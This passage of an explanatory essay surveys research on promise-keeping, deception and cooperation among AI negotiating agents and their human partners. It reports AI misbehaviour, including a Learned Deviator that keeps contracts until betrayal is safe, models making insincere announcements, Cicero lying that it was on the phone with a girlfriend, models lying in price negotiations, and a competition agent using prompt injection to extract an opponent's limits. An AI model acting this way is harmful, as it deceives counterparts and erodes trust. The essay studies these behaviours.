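Both responses last for the rest of the game, but only the victim of a broken contract reacts. Refusing to deal still greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, although they could keep some of it when few of the other players were Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, they won much more often than the deviators.

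Sanctioning Agents are designed never to break a contract, even when doing so would benefit them, which makes them trustworthy at least about contracts. In sufficient numbers, they also beat opponents that cheat at every opportunity. An honest agent that never punished anyone lost badly to the same opponents. Among these programs, at least, agents could keep their word and still win, but only if they retaliated and there were enough of them.

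### A deviator that waits

A Conditional Deviator is an easy target for sanctions because it starts cheating early, often for very little gain. The researchers therefore designed a "Learned Deviator", which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from betrayal exceeds one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. It treats retaliation as a minor threat if none of its contract partners is strong, or if one is already so dominant that that partner would probably attack anyway. Once both conditions hold, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

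Kramár and colleagues tested many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The most successful versions did the following.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins, relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
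| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The deviator wins only slightly more often. If every game has one winner, an advantage of 1.7% means that the deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that advantage over 40,000 games is around 1.4%, so it could be due to chance. The deviator wins more than half of the games in which it betrays someone, but it waits for favourable positions, so we can't attribute all those wins to betrayal.

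Sanctioning thus improved the Learned Deviator's behaviour without making it trustworthy. Its follow-through rate is 99.8%, but it still has an exact rule for when to betray its partners. An ally who judged it by its record would rely on it completely, even on the turn when both conditions for betrayal were met. Kramár and colleagues point out that people also play Diplomacy this way, keeping their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game.

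The Sanctioning Agents' good behaviour isn't completely stable either. The researchers programmed them to punish deviators and keep contracts, but punishing also hurts the punisher, especially when many players cheat. Agents that could learn might stop punishing or start cheating. Kramár and colleagues describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near an equilibrium, and suggest that playing several games against the same opponents might strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

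### Four mechanisms for language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared punishment with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximize its own points. The models played in every possible combination in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate:

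- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets 0.
- **Public goods:** three players decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Paying in 1 returns only 0.5 to the player who paid.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two sellers set prices between 2 and 5. Each does better by slightly undercutting the other, so selfish reasoning pushes both prices down to 2.
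- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

In the table, 0% is the payoff the models would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperated. The figures for individual games are calculated from the published average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
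|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulated population in which models with better results gradually displaced those with worse ones. This selection eliminated the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but favoured cooperation under repetition, mediators or contracts. However, the simulation used fixed scores for existing models, none of which learned to exploit the mechanisms as the Learned Deviator did. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with purpose-built agents to future work.

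### Fixed partners and changing ones

In the repeated games, the same two models (three in the public goods game) played each other, with an 80% chance of another after each round, and could see what had happened in the last three rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round (δ) is at least 50%, so a selfish player had ample reason to cooperate. The models mostly cooperated in this game and the trust game, but far less in the other two.

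It isn't clear that the models weighed future rounds according to the formula, because changing the chance of another round to 70% or 90% made little difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models may have recognized a famous game, although the prompts didn't name it. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the game's simplicity or frequent appearance in training data helps explain the good results.

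Cooperation dropped sharply when partners changed every round. Each model could see its new partner's record, so a model that cheated could still expect later partners to punish it. In theory, the record should also show whom the partner had played against. If Austria breaks a promise to a notorious traitor, a list of Austria's actions alone makes it look like a traitor too, and others may then be reluctant to punish anyone. Yet the models cooperated less when the record included this information.

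In this setting, they also failed to reward good conduct, cooperating less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record. The judge, another language model, found uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of the reasons that models gave in the reputation condition.

Evidence about people is mixed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment with a different game, where people tended to give more when the return came from third parties.

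### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that makes decisions for players who delegate to it, using a rule it publishes in advance. For Austria and Italy, the rule could be to keep both promises if both delegate, and to break the promise of a player who delegates alone. If Italy delegates, Austria gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If Italy refuses, delegating gives Austria the same result as breaking its own promise, so Austria can delegate without risking exploitation.

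A contract leaves the decision to the players but changes their payoffs. Suppose anyone who breaks a promise to a loyal partner must pay that partner 3. The promise-breaker's payoff then falls from 5 to 2, and the partner's rises from 0 to 3.

| | Italy keeps its promise | Italy breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Austria keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Austria breaks its promise** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

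Austria and Italy now each do better by keeping their promises, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect. Unlike repetition, the contract also works in the last round.

In *CoopEval*, the models had to write the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves, then vote on which to use. One good proposal was often enough. Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the weakest models, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so was in their interest.

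Enforceable agreements aren't necessarily fair. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets if everybody contributes. Both averages are very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Enforceable agreements can also harm outsiders. Two Diplomacy players could use a binding contract to destroy a third, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion.

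### Promises with nothing behind them

Tewolde and colleagues left cheap talk (non-binding messages) out of their comparison because in theory it can't resolve these dilemmas. But language models don't always do what game theory predicts, and experiments from 2026 show that such messages can change their behaviour considerably.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played ten-round games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the Austria and Italy example. In half of the games, each model sent its partner a one-sentence message before every move. Across all the games, models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on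 the game.

This may not be evidence that talk builds trust, because the models behaved erratically without messages. Qwen 2.5 switched actions in almost every round, even in a game where cooperating was always the better move. A conflict of interest can't explain that, so the messages may have made the models less erratic rather than helped them resist an incentive to defect. In a separate test, Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions with different texts in the prompt. A real message from the partner reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, and irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4. The researchers measured whether models stuck to an action, not whether they kept their promises.

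Testing directly whether an agent's promises are sincere requires a record of its plans, which was missing from the dispute over Cicero's honesty. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to state a private plan, then make a public announcement, then act. When a model departed from its announcement, its private plan usually already included the departure, and in the conditions with the most deception this happened more than 90% of the time. To the extent that the stated plans can be trusted, the models made these promises insincerely rather than changing their minds later.

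Shi and colleagues also found that the same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so a test in one game reveals little about a model's honesty in the next. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A model that always kept its word was therefore at a disadvantage throughout, like the Diplomacy agents that honoured contracts with agents that broke them.

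### Deterrence, trustworthiness and human partners

Retaliation, reputation and contracts reduce the number of situations in which an agent benefits from breaking a promise. They don't make the agent trustworthy, because they give it no reason to keep a promise when it would still gain by breaking it, such as on the last turn of a game or when nobody can prove the breach. In *CoopEval*, the models most often justified their choices by their own payoff and by strategic calculation, so there is little reason to expect them to keep cooperating once these mechanisms are removed.

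A mediator is different because the agent gives up the chance to betray anyone. The players still have to trust the mediator, but it has a public rule and no stake in the game. Similarly, the Sanctioning Agents kept their contracts because the researchers built them to, not because punishment deterred them. Developers could also build an agent to keep its agreements with people, but those people would need some way to verify this, and the Learned Deviator shows that a good record isn't enough.

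Deterrence may be enough for someone who only needs an agent to behave well in the short term. But punishment, reputation and binding agreements each depend on conditions that the experiments provided automatically and that human partners may not have.

| Mechanism | What it needs with human partners |
|---|---|
| Repetition with punishment | The same partner again, a memory of what it did, the power to retaliate, and no known last round |
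| Reputation | A lasting identity, and a record that strangers can read and believe |
| Mediator | Players willing to hand over their decision, and a mediator that follows its published rule |
| Contract | A clear test of whether someone broke it, and an enforcer who can make them pay |

Players in Cicero's league couldn't identify each other because usernames were hidden. An agent that can return under a new name has little reputation to lose. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggested that people lied to Cicero because they didn't expect it to hold a grudge. If so, getting people to keep their promises also requires an agent to remember broken ones and let its partners see that it does.

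Conduct must also be observable, and the partner has to interpret it correctly. Suppose that Italy retaliates permanently with probability *q* when Austria betrays it, and otherwise accepts an excuse and carries on. Austria gains 2 from one betrayal and risks losing 2 in every later round, so Austria stays loyal only if

*q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

To deter betrayal, Italy has to retaliate against at least a quarter of betrayals at δ = 0.8 and at least two thirds at δ = 0.6. Each time Italy accepts an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", *q* falls and another betrayal becomes more attractive.

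An agent may also punish the wrong player. Kramár and colleagues' agents could always tell whether someone had broken a contract, because each contract was a list of permitted orders. But people make promises in ordinary language, full of conditions and half-finished plans. Wongkamjan and colleagues' program was wrong in about half of its accusations. A Sanctioning Agent that relied on it would direct about half of its retaliation at players who had done nothing wrong, and those players might reasonably conclude that the agent couldn't be trusted.

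Full-press Diplomacy has no enforcer, so its players can't use binding contracts or mediators without changing the rules. They can rely only on retaliation, reputation and talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a language model, describes communication in such encounters as "almost entirely untested".

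## Trust: how people treat a partner they know to be a machine

If Austria learns halfway through a game of Diplomacy that Italy is a program, Italy is still as likely to keep its next promise as before, but Austria may treat it differently. People can therefore distrust a trustworthy agent or trust one that doesn't deserve it, as players did whenever they forgave an attack by Cicero because of a false excuse.

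Austria's behaviour could change in three ways. It might cooperate less. It might expect Italy to keep its word, but take advantage of that more readily than it would with a person. Or it might expect a program to reason better than a person, and plan its moves accordingly. Any of these could lead to the same attack on Venice, so researchers need to ask players what they expect as well as record their moves.

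### A program that kept its word

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) set out to build a program that could cooperate with people over many rounds of a game. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across the 144 simplest two-player games. S++, which performed best overall, quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but it reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other in these games either.

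S++ chooses among ready-made strategies, such as one that offers a fair compromise and punishes a partner who departs from it. It also has an aspiration level, the average payoff it expects to be able to get, and considers only strategies that could reach that level. After following one strategy for several rounds, it adjusts its aspiration to what it has earned:

new aspiration = w × old aspiration + (1 − w) × average payoff

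Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. In the example of Austria and Italy, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player. If w is 0.9 and S++ starts with an aspiration of 3 but earns only 1 per round, its aspiration drops to 2.8. It will then consider strategies that settle for less than full cooperation.

The researchers then added messaging to the program and called the new version S# ("S sharp"). At the start of each round, both players can choose messages from a fixed list. S# takes its messages from the strategy it is following, so its proposals describe what it is about to do. It also favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.

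In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each other and with S#. The computer screen hid who their partner was. Letting players send messages doubled the share of rounds in which both cooperated, whether people were paired with each other or with S#. S# sent more threats and hateful remarks than people did, and less praise, but it typically carried out the plans it proposed and seldom stopped cooperating once cooperation was established. Many people did stop, which nearly always left them worse off, and a sizable share broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, they would have cooperated with each other almost as well as copies of S# did.

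S# was effective with people while mostly keeping its word, without contracts or an outside enforcer. Cicero's messages also came from its plans, but Cicero made a new plan whenever a message arrived, while S# kept to a strategy for several rounds. But these games rewarded loyalty, so the experiment hardly tested whether S# would keep a promise when doing so was against its interests. S++ had also learned to bully some weaker algorithms, so S# may have behaved well partly because its partners wouldn't tolerate bad behaviour. Many participants also couldn't tell S# from a person.

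### One program under two labels

Several of the same researchers then tested what happens when people know their partner is a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 online workers play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half played with S++ and half with another person. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. Of the 348 people who played with S++, 188 knew it was a bot and 160 believed it was human.

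Across partners labeled as humans and partners labeled as bots, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with another person. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. S++ got more cooperation than real people did when players thought it was human, but less when they knew it was a bot. The known bot caught up only late in the game, and only because cooperation between people had declined.

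Over 50 rounds, ten percentage points amounts to about five fewer cooperative moves. With the payoffs from the Austria and Italy example, the bot would lose 3 or 4 points for each of these, or 15 to 20 in total, compared with the 150 it would earn from unbroken cooperation. The bot was equally willing to cooperate at the start under either label, so its own conduct can't explain why the difference arose.

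Labelling the partner as human or bot made no clear difference in the first round. In the second, believing the partner was human raised the odds of cooperating by about 60%, whatever the partner had done in the first. The partner's cooperation in the first round had a larger effect, raising the odds by about 170%. So people responded to how a bot behaved, but cooperated with it less than with a supposed person who had behaved the same way.

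The difference didn't clearly shrink over the 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people don't recover from their bias even after experiencing the bot's cooperation. But when people defected, S++ lowered its aspiration, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation, and it did so more when people knew they were playing a bot. The difference may therefore have lasted partly because people's defections made the bot less cooperative, which in turn discouraged people from cooperating. An experiment with a partner that never adapted would separate the initial bias from this feedback.

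The researchers also told 190 people that, according to the data, they would do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this had almost no effect. They didn't let the bot send messages, which had been decisive for S#, so we don't know whether a bot that makes and keeps promises would suffer the same loss when people know it is a machine.

### Trusting a machine and taking advantage of it

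People may cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, which is the simplest explanation, or because they expect it to cooperate but feel freer to exploit it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these two explanations. Participants in the United States played one round of one game with either another person or an AI agent. The researchers told them that the AI was being developed to reason like a human. It cooperated exactly as often as people had in the same role.

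The Trust game separates the two explanations best. The first player can end the game, giving each player 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player, who can then choose 70 points for each or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Since the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, taking the 100 can't be a precaution against betrayal.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues later ran two of the games in Japan with translated instructions (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). The table shows how often people cooperated with each kind of partner.

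| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |

American first players trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person. The second players also expected about as much cooperation from an AI (83%) as from a person (79%). But when the first player cooperated, only 34% of second players cooperated in return with an AI, compared with 75% with a person.

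The other games support this reading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate can gain by defecting, and Americans defected more often against an AI than against a human. In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner leaves the partner with nothing, but it also lowers the player's own payoff from 100 to 50. If people mainly wanted to beat machines, they should still have defected more often against an AI in this game, but the difference between AI and human partners was small and could easily be chance.

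On these figures, a first player who cooperates with an American can expect about 53 points (0.75 × 70) if the American thinks the first player is a person, and about 24 (0.34 × 70) if the American thinks it is an AI. Ending the game at once gives the first player 30. A person can therefore expect more from cooperating, while a known machine can expect more from ending the game, even if the two would behave identically. In Japan a known machine could expect about 39 points from cooperating, so it should still cooperate.

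Americans reported feeling guilty after exploiting a person but not after exploiting an AI. Taking points from a program isn't obviously wrong, though. Participants may reasonably have thought that nobody would lose by their selfishness, because the description of the AI they read didn't mention anyone who would receive its winnings. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational. But when an agent plays for someone else, a real person bears the loss.

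The Japanese results show that this treatment of machines isn't universal. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The 2025 paper says that people in Japan were no more willing to exploit machines than humans, which is slightly too strong. Japanese second players in the Trust game cooperated ten percentage points less often with an AI than with a human. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a modest real effect. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. The reason is unclear because the two countries differ in many ways.

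In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people lied to Cicero at more than twice the rate they lied to each other, which fits the American pattern. But those players also often suspected Cicero of lying, so mistrust may have influenced them more than it influenced players of the Trust game.

### Expecting a rational machine

Language models can seem much cleverer than a bot that only chooses between two symbols. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested whether people play differently against these models. In their laboratory, 72 students played in groups of three. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3, or a share of it in a tie.

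If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50, so a good answer would be around 33. A player who expects the others to work this out might choose 22, and one who expects them to go a step further would choose lower still. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the game's equilibrium. A person's choice therefore gives some idea of how far they expect their opponents to reason.

The students first played against each other and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice fell from 29 to 23, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six explained that the models could work out the equilibrium. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize. This expectation is odd, because the group receives £3 in total whether the players share the prize or one player wins it.

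The students overestimated the models they faced. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 had both chosen 50, apparently without getting far with the problem. The error didn't reduce the students' winnings, because any number from 0 to 49 wins the whole prize against two opponents who choose 50. Even a student who chose 0 because they expected perfect reasoning won the £3. In some other games, people could lose heavily by overestimating a machine.

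The size of the shift is uncertain because everyone played against people first and may have understood the game better when they played against the models. In one of the four sessions, this version of the game was the first task. Without that session, the difference in the average fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rose, from 6% to 17%, but the rise was only marginally significant.

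Barak and Costa-Gomes also attribute the rise mainly to the strongest reasoners, but their figures for this group are inconsistent. They classify 12 students as strong reasoners but include 17 in one of their tests. They report that the group chose 36% of the 11 zeros, which is four, but attribute six to it when they describe the students' explanations. The finding that some people expect more from a language model is therefore safer than any claim about who those people are.

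Newer models might come closer to these expectations. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) interprets 15 studies as showing that language models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. This is weak support because Teo takes many of the results from abstracts, two of the studies had no human participants, and most of the models named are several years old.

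The 2025 papers rely on older data or older models. The Japanese participants made their choices in 2021, and the students in 2024 played with models that were already old. In O'Neill and colleagues' Risk-like game, people played against recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro but never against other people, so those games can't show whether people treat today's models worse than they treat each other.

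### Why Meta didn't tell Cicero's opponents

Meta's team hid Cicero's identity from its opponents in the 2022 league partly because players in earlier games had tried to find the agent and attack it. In their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues add that they wanted to test how well Cicero could pass as a person. They also expected that disclosure could bias players for or against it, especially in a study comparing people with machines.

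The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents. After the experiment, the researchers informed everyone who had played with Cicero, gave them a way to get in touch, and asked players for consent before publishing their conversations.

Hiding that an agent is a machine is a reasonable way to test its skill. If six players attack it because it is a machine, its score reflects their reaction to machines more than its ability to negotiate. But no experiment had Cicero play some games identified as a machine and others presented as a person, so nobody knows how much its score depended on players believing it was human.

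Staying hidden also affected what Cicero said about itself. After its servers failed for ten minutes during one game, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. Like Cicero's other excuses, this one probably came from the dialogue model imitating people, not from Cicero's planner.

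Better filters could have removed this particular claim, and "Sorry, I'm back now" would have been true without revealing that the agent was a machine. But if a player asks "Are you a bot?", a hidden agent has to lie, reveal itself, or dodge the question and invite suspicion. An agent that must stay hidden therefore can't promise to answer honestly about itself.

An agent that stays silent about being a machine to avoid losing people's cooperation is deceiving them, even if it keeps every promise about its moves.

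### The case for a right to know

Park and colleagues call for "bot-or-not" laws, which would require developers to make AI systems clearly distinguishable from people. In its supplement, Meta's team mentions mandatory disclosure in commercial and political uses as one safeguard against manipulation, and calls for more research on such safeguards before anyone deploys systems like Cicero in the real world. The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the bot experiment for Nature Middle East (2019), favoured giving people a default right to know when they are dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that developers pursuing efficiency can easily overlook the hard-to-measure benefits of contact with other people.

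Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with machines should decide whether the machines may hide what they are, since anything else would violate those people's autonomy and dignity. But an agent can't ask each partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree on a general policy in advance, knowing that machines would sometimes deceive them under it.

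They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen to hide who is playing. The comparison helps their case but doesn't fully support it, because the jurors know about the screen and hold no false belief about the musician. Cicero's opponents thought they were playing with six other people. Meta's no-press tournament was much closer to a blind audition, since everyone knew that a machine was present but not which player it was.

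That kind of partial disclosure could protect an agent from some prejudice without deceiving anyone about the game they have joined. But it works only in a group, because someone negotiating with a single partner would know that the partner is the machine.

### Whether the loss could fade

An agent that discloses it is a machine can lose cooperation that a disguised one would keep, but the size of the loss varied widely across these experiments. It was large for American second players in the Trust game, about ten points with S++, and undetectable in the Stag Hunt and in the Japanese Prisoner's Dilemma. Since the loss varies so much with the country and the payoffs, it could also change over time. The main evidence against this is that the gap with S++ persisted for 50 rounds, but each person in that experiment met only one bot, within a single session, and couldn't look up how it had treated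 anyone else.

If people cooperate less with machines because they mistrust them, a visible record of kept promises should reassure them. If people instead exploit machines that they already expect to cooperate, the same record could make matters worse by showing that they can safely betray the agent. The agent would then also need a record of responding to betrayal.

The Trust game shows why. Suppose the same two players repeat it, and the first player never cooperates again after a betrayal. A loyal second player gets 70 every round. A disloyal one gets 100 once and 30 from then on. Let g be the number of points that the second player would give up to avoid the guilt of a betrayal, and let δ again be the weight of the next round. Loyalty pays if

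70/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 − g + 30δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least (30 − g)/(70 − g). With a guilt worth 20 points, a δ of 0.2 is enough. With no guilt at all, δ has to be about 0.43. A machine that people feel no guilt about exploiting therefore needs a better prospect of future dealings, or a harsher response to betrayal, to get the same loyalty as a person.

Researchers could test whether the loss fades by having people play with a current language model over several weeks, with changing partners and real money at stake. Some participants would know which partners were machines, while others would know only that some might be. The researchers could show some participants an accurate record of each partner's past conduct, vary whether that record included retaliation, and vary whether a real person received the machine's winnings. They would need to ask participants to predict their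 partner's move before each choice, because someone who mistrusts a partner and someone who wants to exploit it can make the same move.

If experience reduces mistrust, people should come to expect more cooperation from the machine over the weeks and cooperate more themselves. If the problem is that people exploit the machine, they should expect it to cooperate from the start, and their own cooperation should increase only with machines that retaliate or that play on behalf of a person.

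Such a study would have to be large. If each person makes one choice and about half of them cooperate, reliably detecting a ten-point gap between two groups takes nearly 400 people per group. Showing that experience had halved the gap would take four groups of about 3,000. Observing many choices per person would reduce these numbers, but a few dozen volunteers playing a handful of games would still be too few.

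## Beyond the board game: bargaining for money and on a person's behalf

Cicero and its successors have mostly played games with unusual rules, but people also use AI agents to bargain over real money. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use them for supplier deals at scale. An agent that bargains for someone else has a duty that a Diplomacy player doesn't, because that person bears the consequences of its mistakes and its scruples.

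### What is unusual about Diplomacy

At least five features of Diplomacy could affect how well an honest agent does. In the table, "cheaper" means that an agent gives up less by being honest than it would in Diplomacy, and "dearer" means that it gives up more.

| In Diplomacy | In most real negotiations | Honesty should be |
|---|---|---|
| Only one player can win | Both sides can gain from a deal, though they compete over its terms | Cheaper |
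| Everyone accepts lying as part of the game | Most people resent lies about facts, though many expect some bluffing about price | Unclear |
| Orders show within minutes whether a player kept a promise | The other side may discover a false claim months later, or never | Dearer |
| Online players can hide behind new names | Firms and regular traders have names to protect, though strangers may deal only once | Cheaper |
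| No outside authority enforces promises | Courts enforce contracts and punish some frauds | Cheaper, for whatever they can prove |

The second row is unclear because two effects oppose each other. A car dealer caught lying about the brakes loses far more goodwill than a player caught lying about Venice. But people who expect the truth are easier to fool. In the promise between Austria and Italy, the gain from betrayal grew with the partner's trust, and a dealer should likewise gain more by lying to a buyer who trusts him.

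Enforcement also has limits, because it can ensure that a deal is carried out but not that the deal is good. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) contrasts Diplomacy's informal promises with a simulation of trade talks in which a program checks every signed agreement and then carries it out. One agent reached agreement 75% of the time, yet finished with an economic score of only 57.1. An agent that learned from the results of its earlier deals scored 68.8. No people took part, but the same problem could arise with any contract that a court can enforce.

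If the table is right, an agent should lose fairly little by being honest about terms that go into a contract, and more by being honest about things nobody can check, such as its reasons, its other offers and the lowest price it would take.

### Feigned interest and the price of a property

An early example of that kind of claim appears in *Deal or No Deal?*, a 2017 paper by Mike Lewis, who later worked on Cicero, and colleagues at Facebook. In the paper's game, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and each player knows only what the items are worth to them. The researchers trained agents to imitate human negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for the value of the items they obtained. Some of the trained agents learned to feign interest in an item they didn't value so that they could later give it up as a concession.

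Suppose an agent wants only the hat. If it asks for the hat and the ball, then gives up the ball with feigned reluctance, its partner may feel obliged to give up the hat. Nobody programmed this trick, it breaks no promise, and the final division of the items doesn't reveal it.

Current models can bargain at least as well as trained people. In *PieArena*, students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school bargained with GPT-5. In the first exercise, the students were selling a property and negotiated only the price. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students took 39.7%.

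However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no student bought the property from another student. The buyer's role may have been easier, so the figures don't show how much of the advantage came from GPT-5's skill.

The second exercise, a job offer with several terms to settle, is a fairer test because the students and GPT-5 each played both roles. The students had just taken lessons in trading one term against another, and GPT-5 had extra software that helped it plan and keep track of the talks. In 40 sessions, the students took 53.8% of the surplus, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

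*PieArena* reports lies only for negotiations between models, and a language model judged what counted as a lie. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50.4% in the price negotiation and 23.3% in those with several issues, and the rates for OpenAI's o4-mini-high were 46.8% and 6.4%. The researchers suggest that someone negotiating only over price has little to offer except claims about costs, urgency and rival bids, which the other side can't check. We would expect this pattern from the third row of the table.

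Grok-4 negotiated well with few lies, but models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus. A one-unit increase in the difference between the two models' lie rates was associated with a gain of 3.2 percentage points. If the rate runs from 0 to 1, a one-unit difference means that one model always lies and the other never does. Models that the judge rated as having a better reputation tended to get less. These are correlations, so the lies themselves may not have helped, since a model that bargains hard may both lie more and get more.

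### A competition that scored both sides

Other experiments also measured how the other side felt afterwards. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job. The organisers scored how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied its counterpart was, and how quickly they reached a deal.

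The results here come from the first version of the paper, which covers about 120,000 negotiations. A later version covers 182,812, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

The agent that claimed the most value did so partly through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the language model reading it obeys them. It used these commands to make the opposing agent reveal what it was prepared to offer, then answered any worse proposal with "how am I supposed to do that?", a question borrowed from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Its counterparts' satisfaction was in the bottom 4% of the competition, so it did not win the overall prize.

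The best all-round agent instead had instructions to prepare by working out its goals, its price range and the other side's likely priorities before it began, and to keep this analysis secret. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction and the 99th for value created. So an agent could do very well for itself and leave the other side content, at least when the other side was a copy of GPT-4o-mini.

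Vaccaro and colleagues also rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied, but claimed less of the value in those deals. Dominant agents claimed more value from their deals but created less. Warmth seems to have helped mainly by keeping talks from breaking down.

The AI counterparts' satisfaction is only a rough guide to people's satisfaction. In an unfinished part of the study, 259 people had negotiated with the agents 1,550 times. Their ratings correlated with those of the AI counterparts at 0.54, which accounts for about 29% of the variation. The competition also didn't score honesty, so an agent could have misled its counterparts throughout and still ranked highly if they were satisfied.

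### A week of trading among colleagues

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let its models buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's agent then traded on an office messaging channel with these instructions and a budget of $100. Nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

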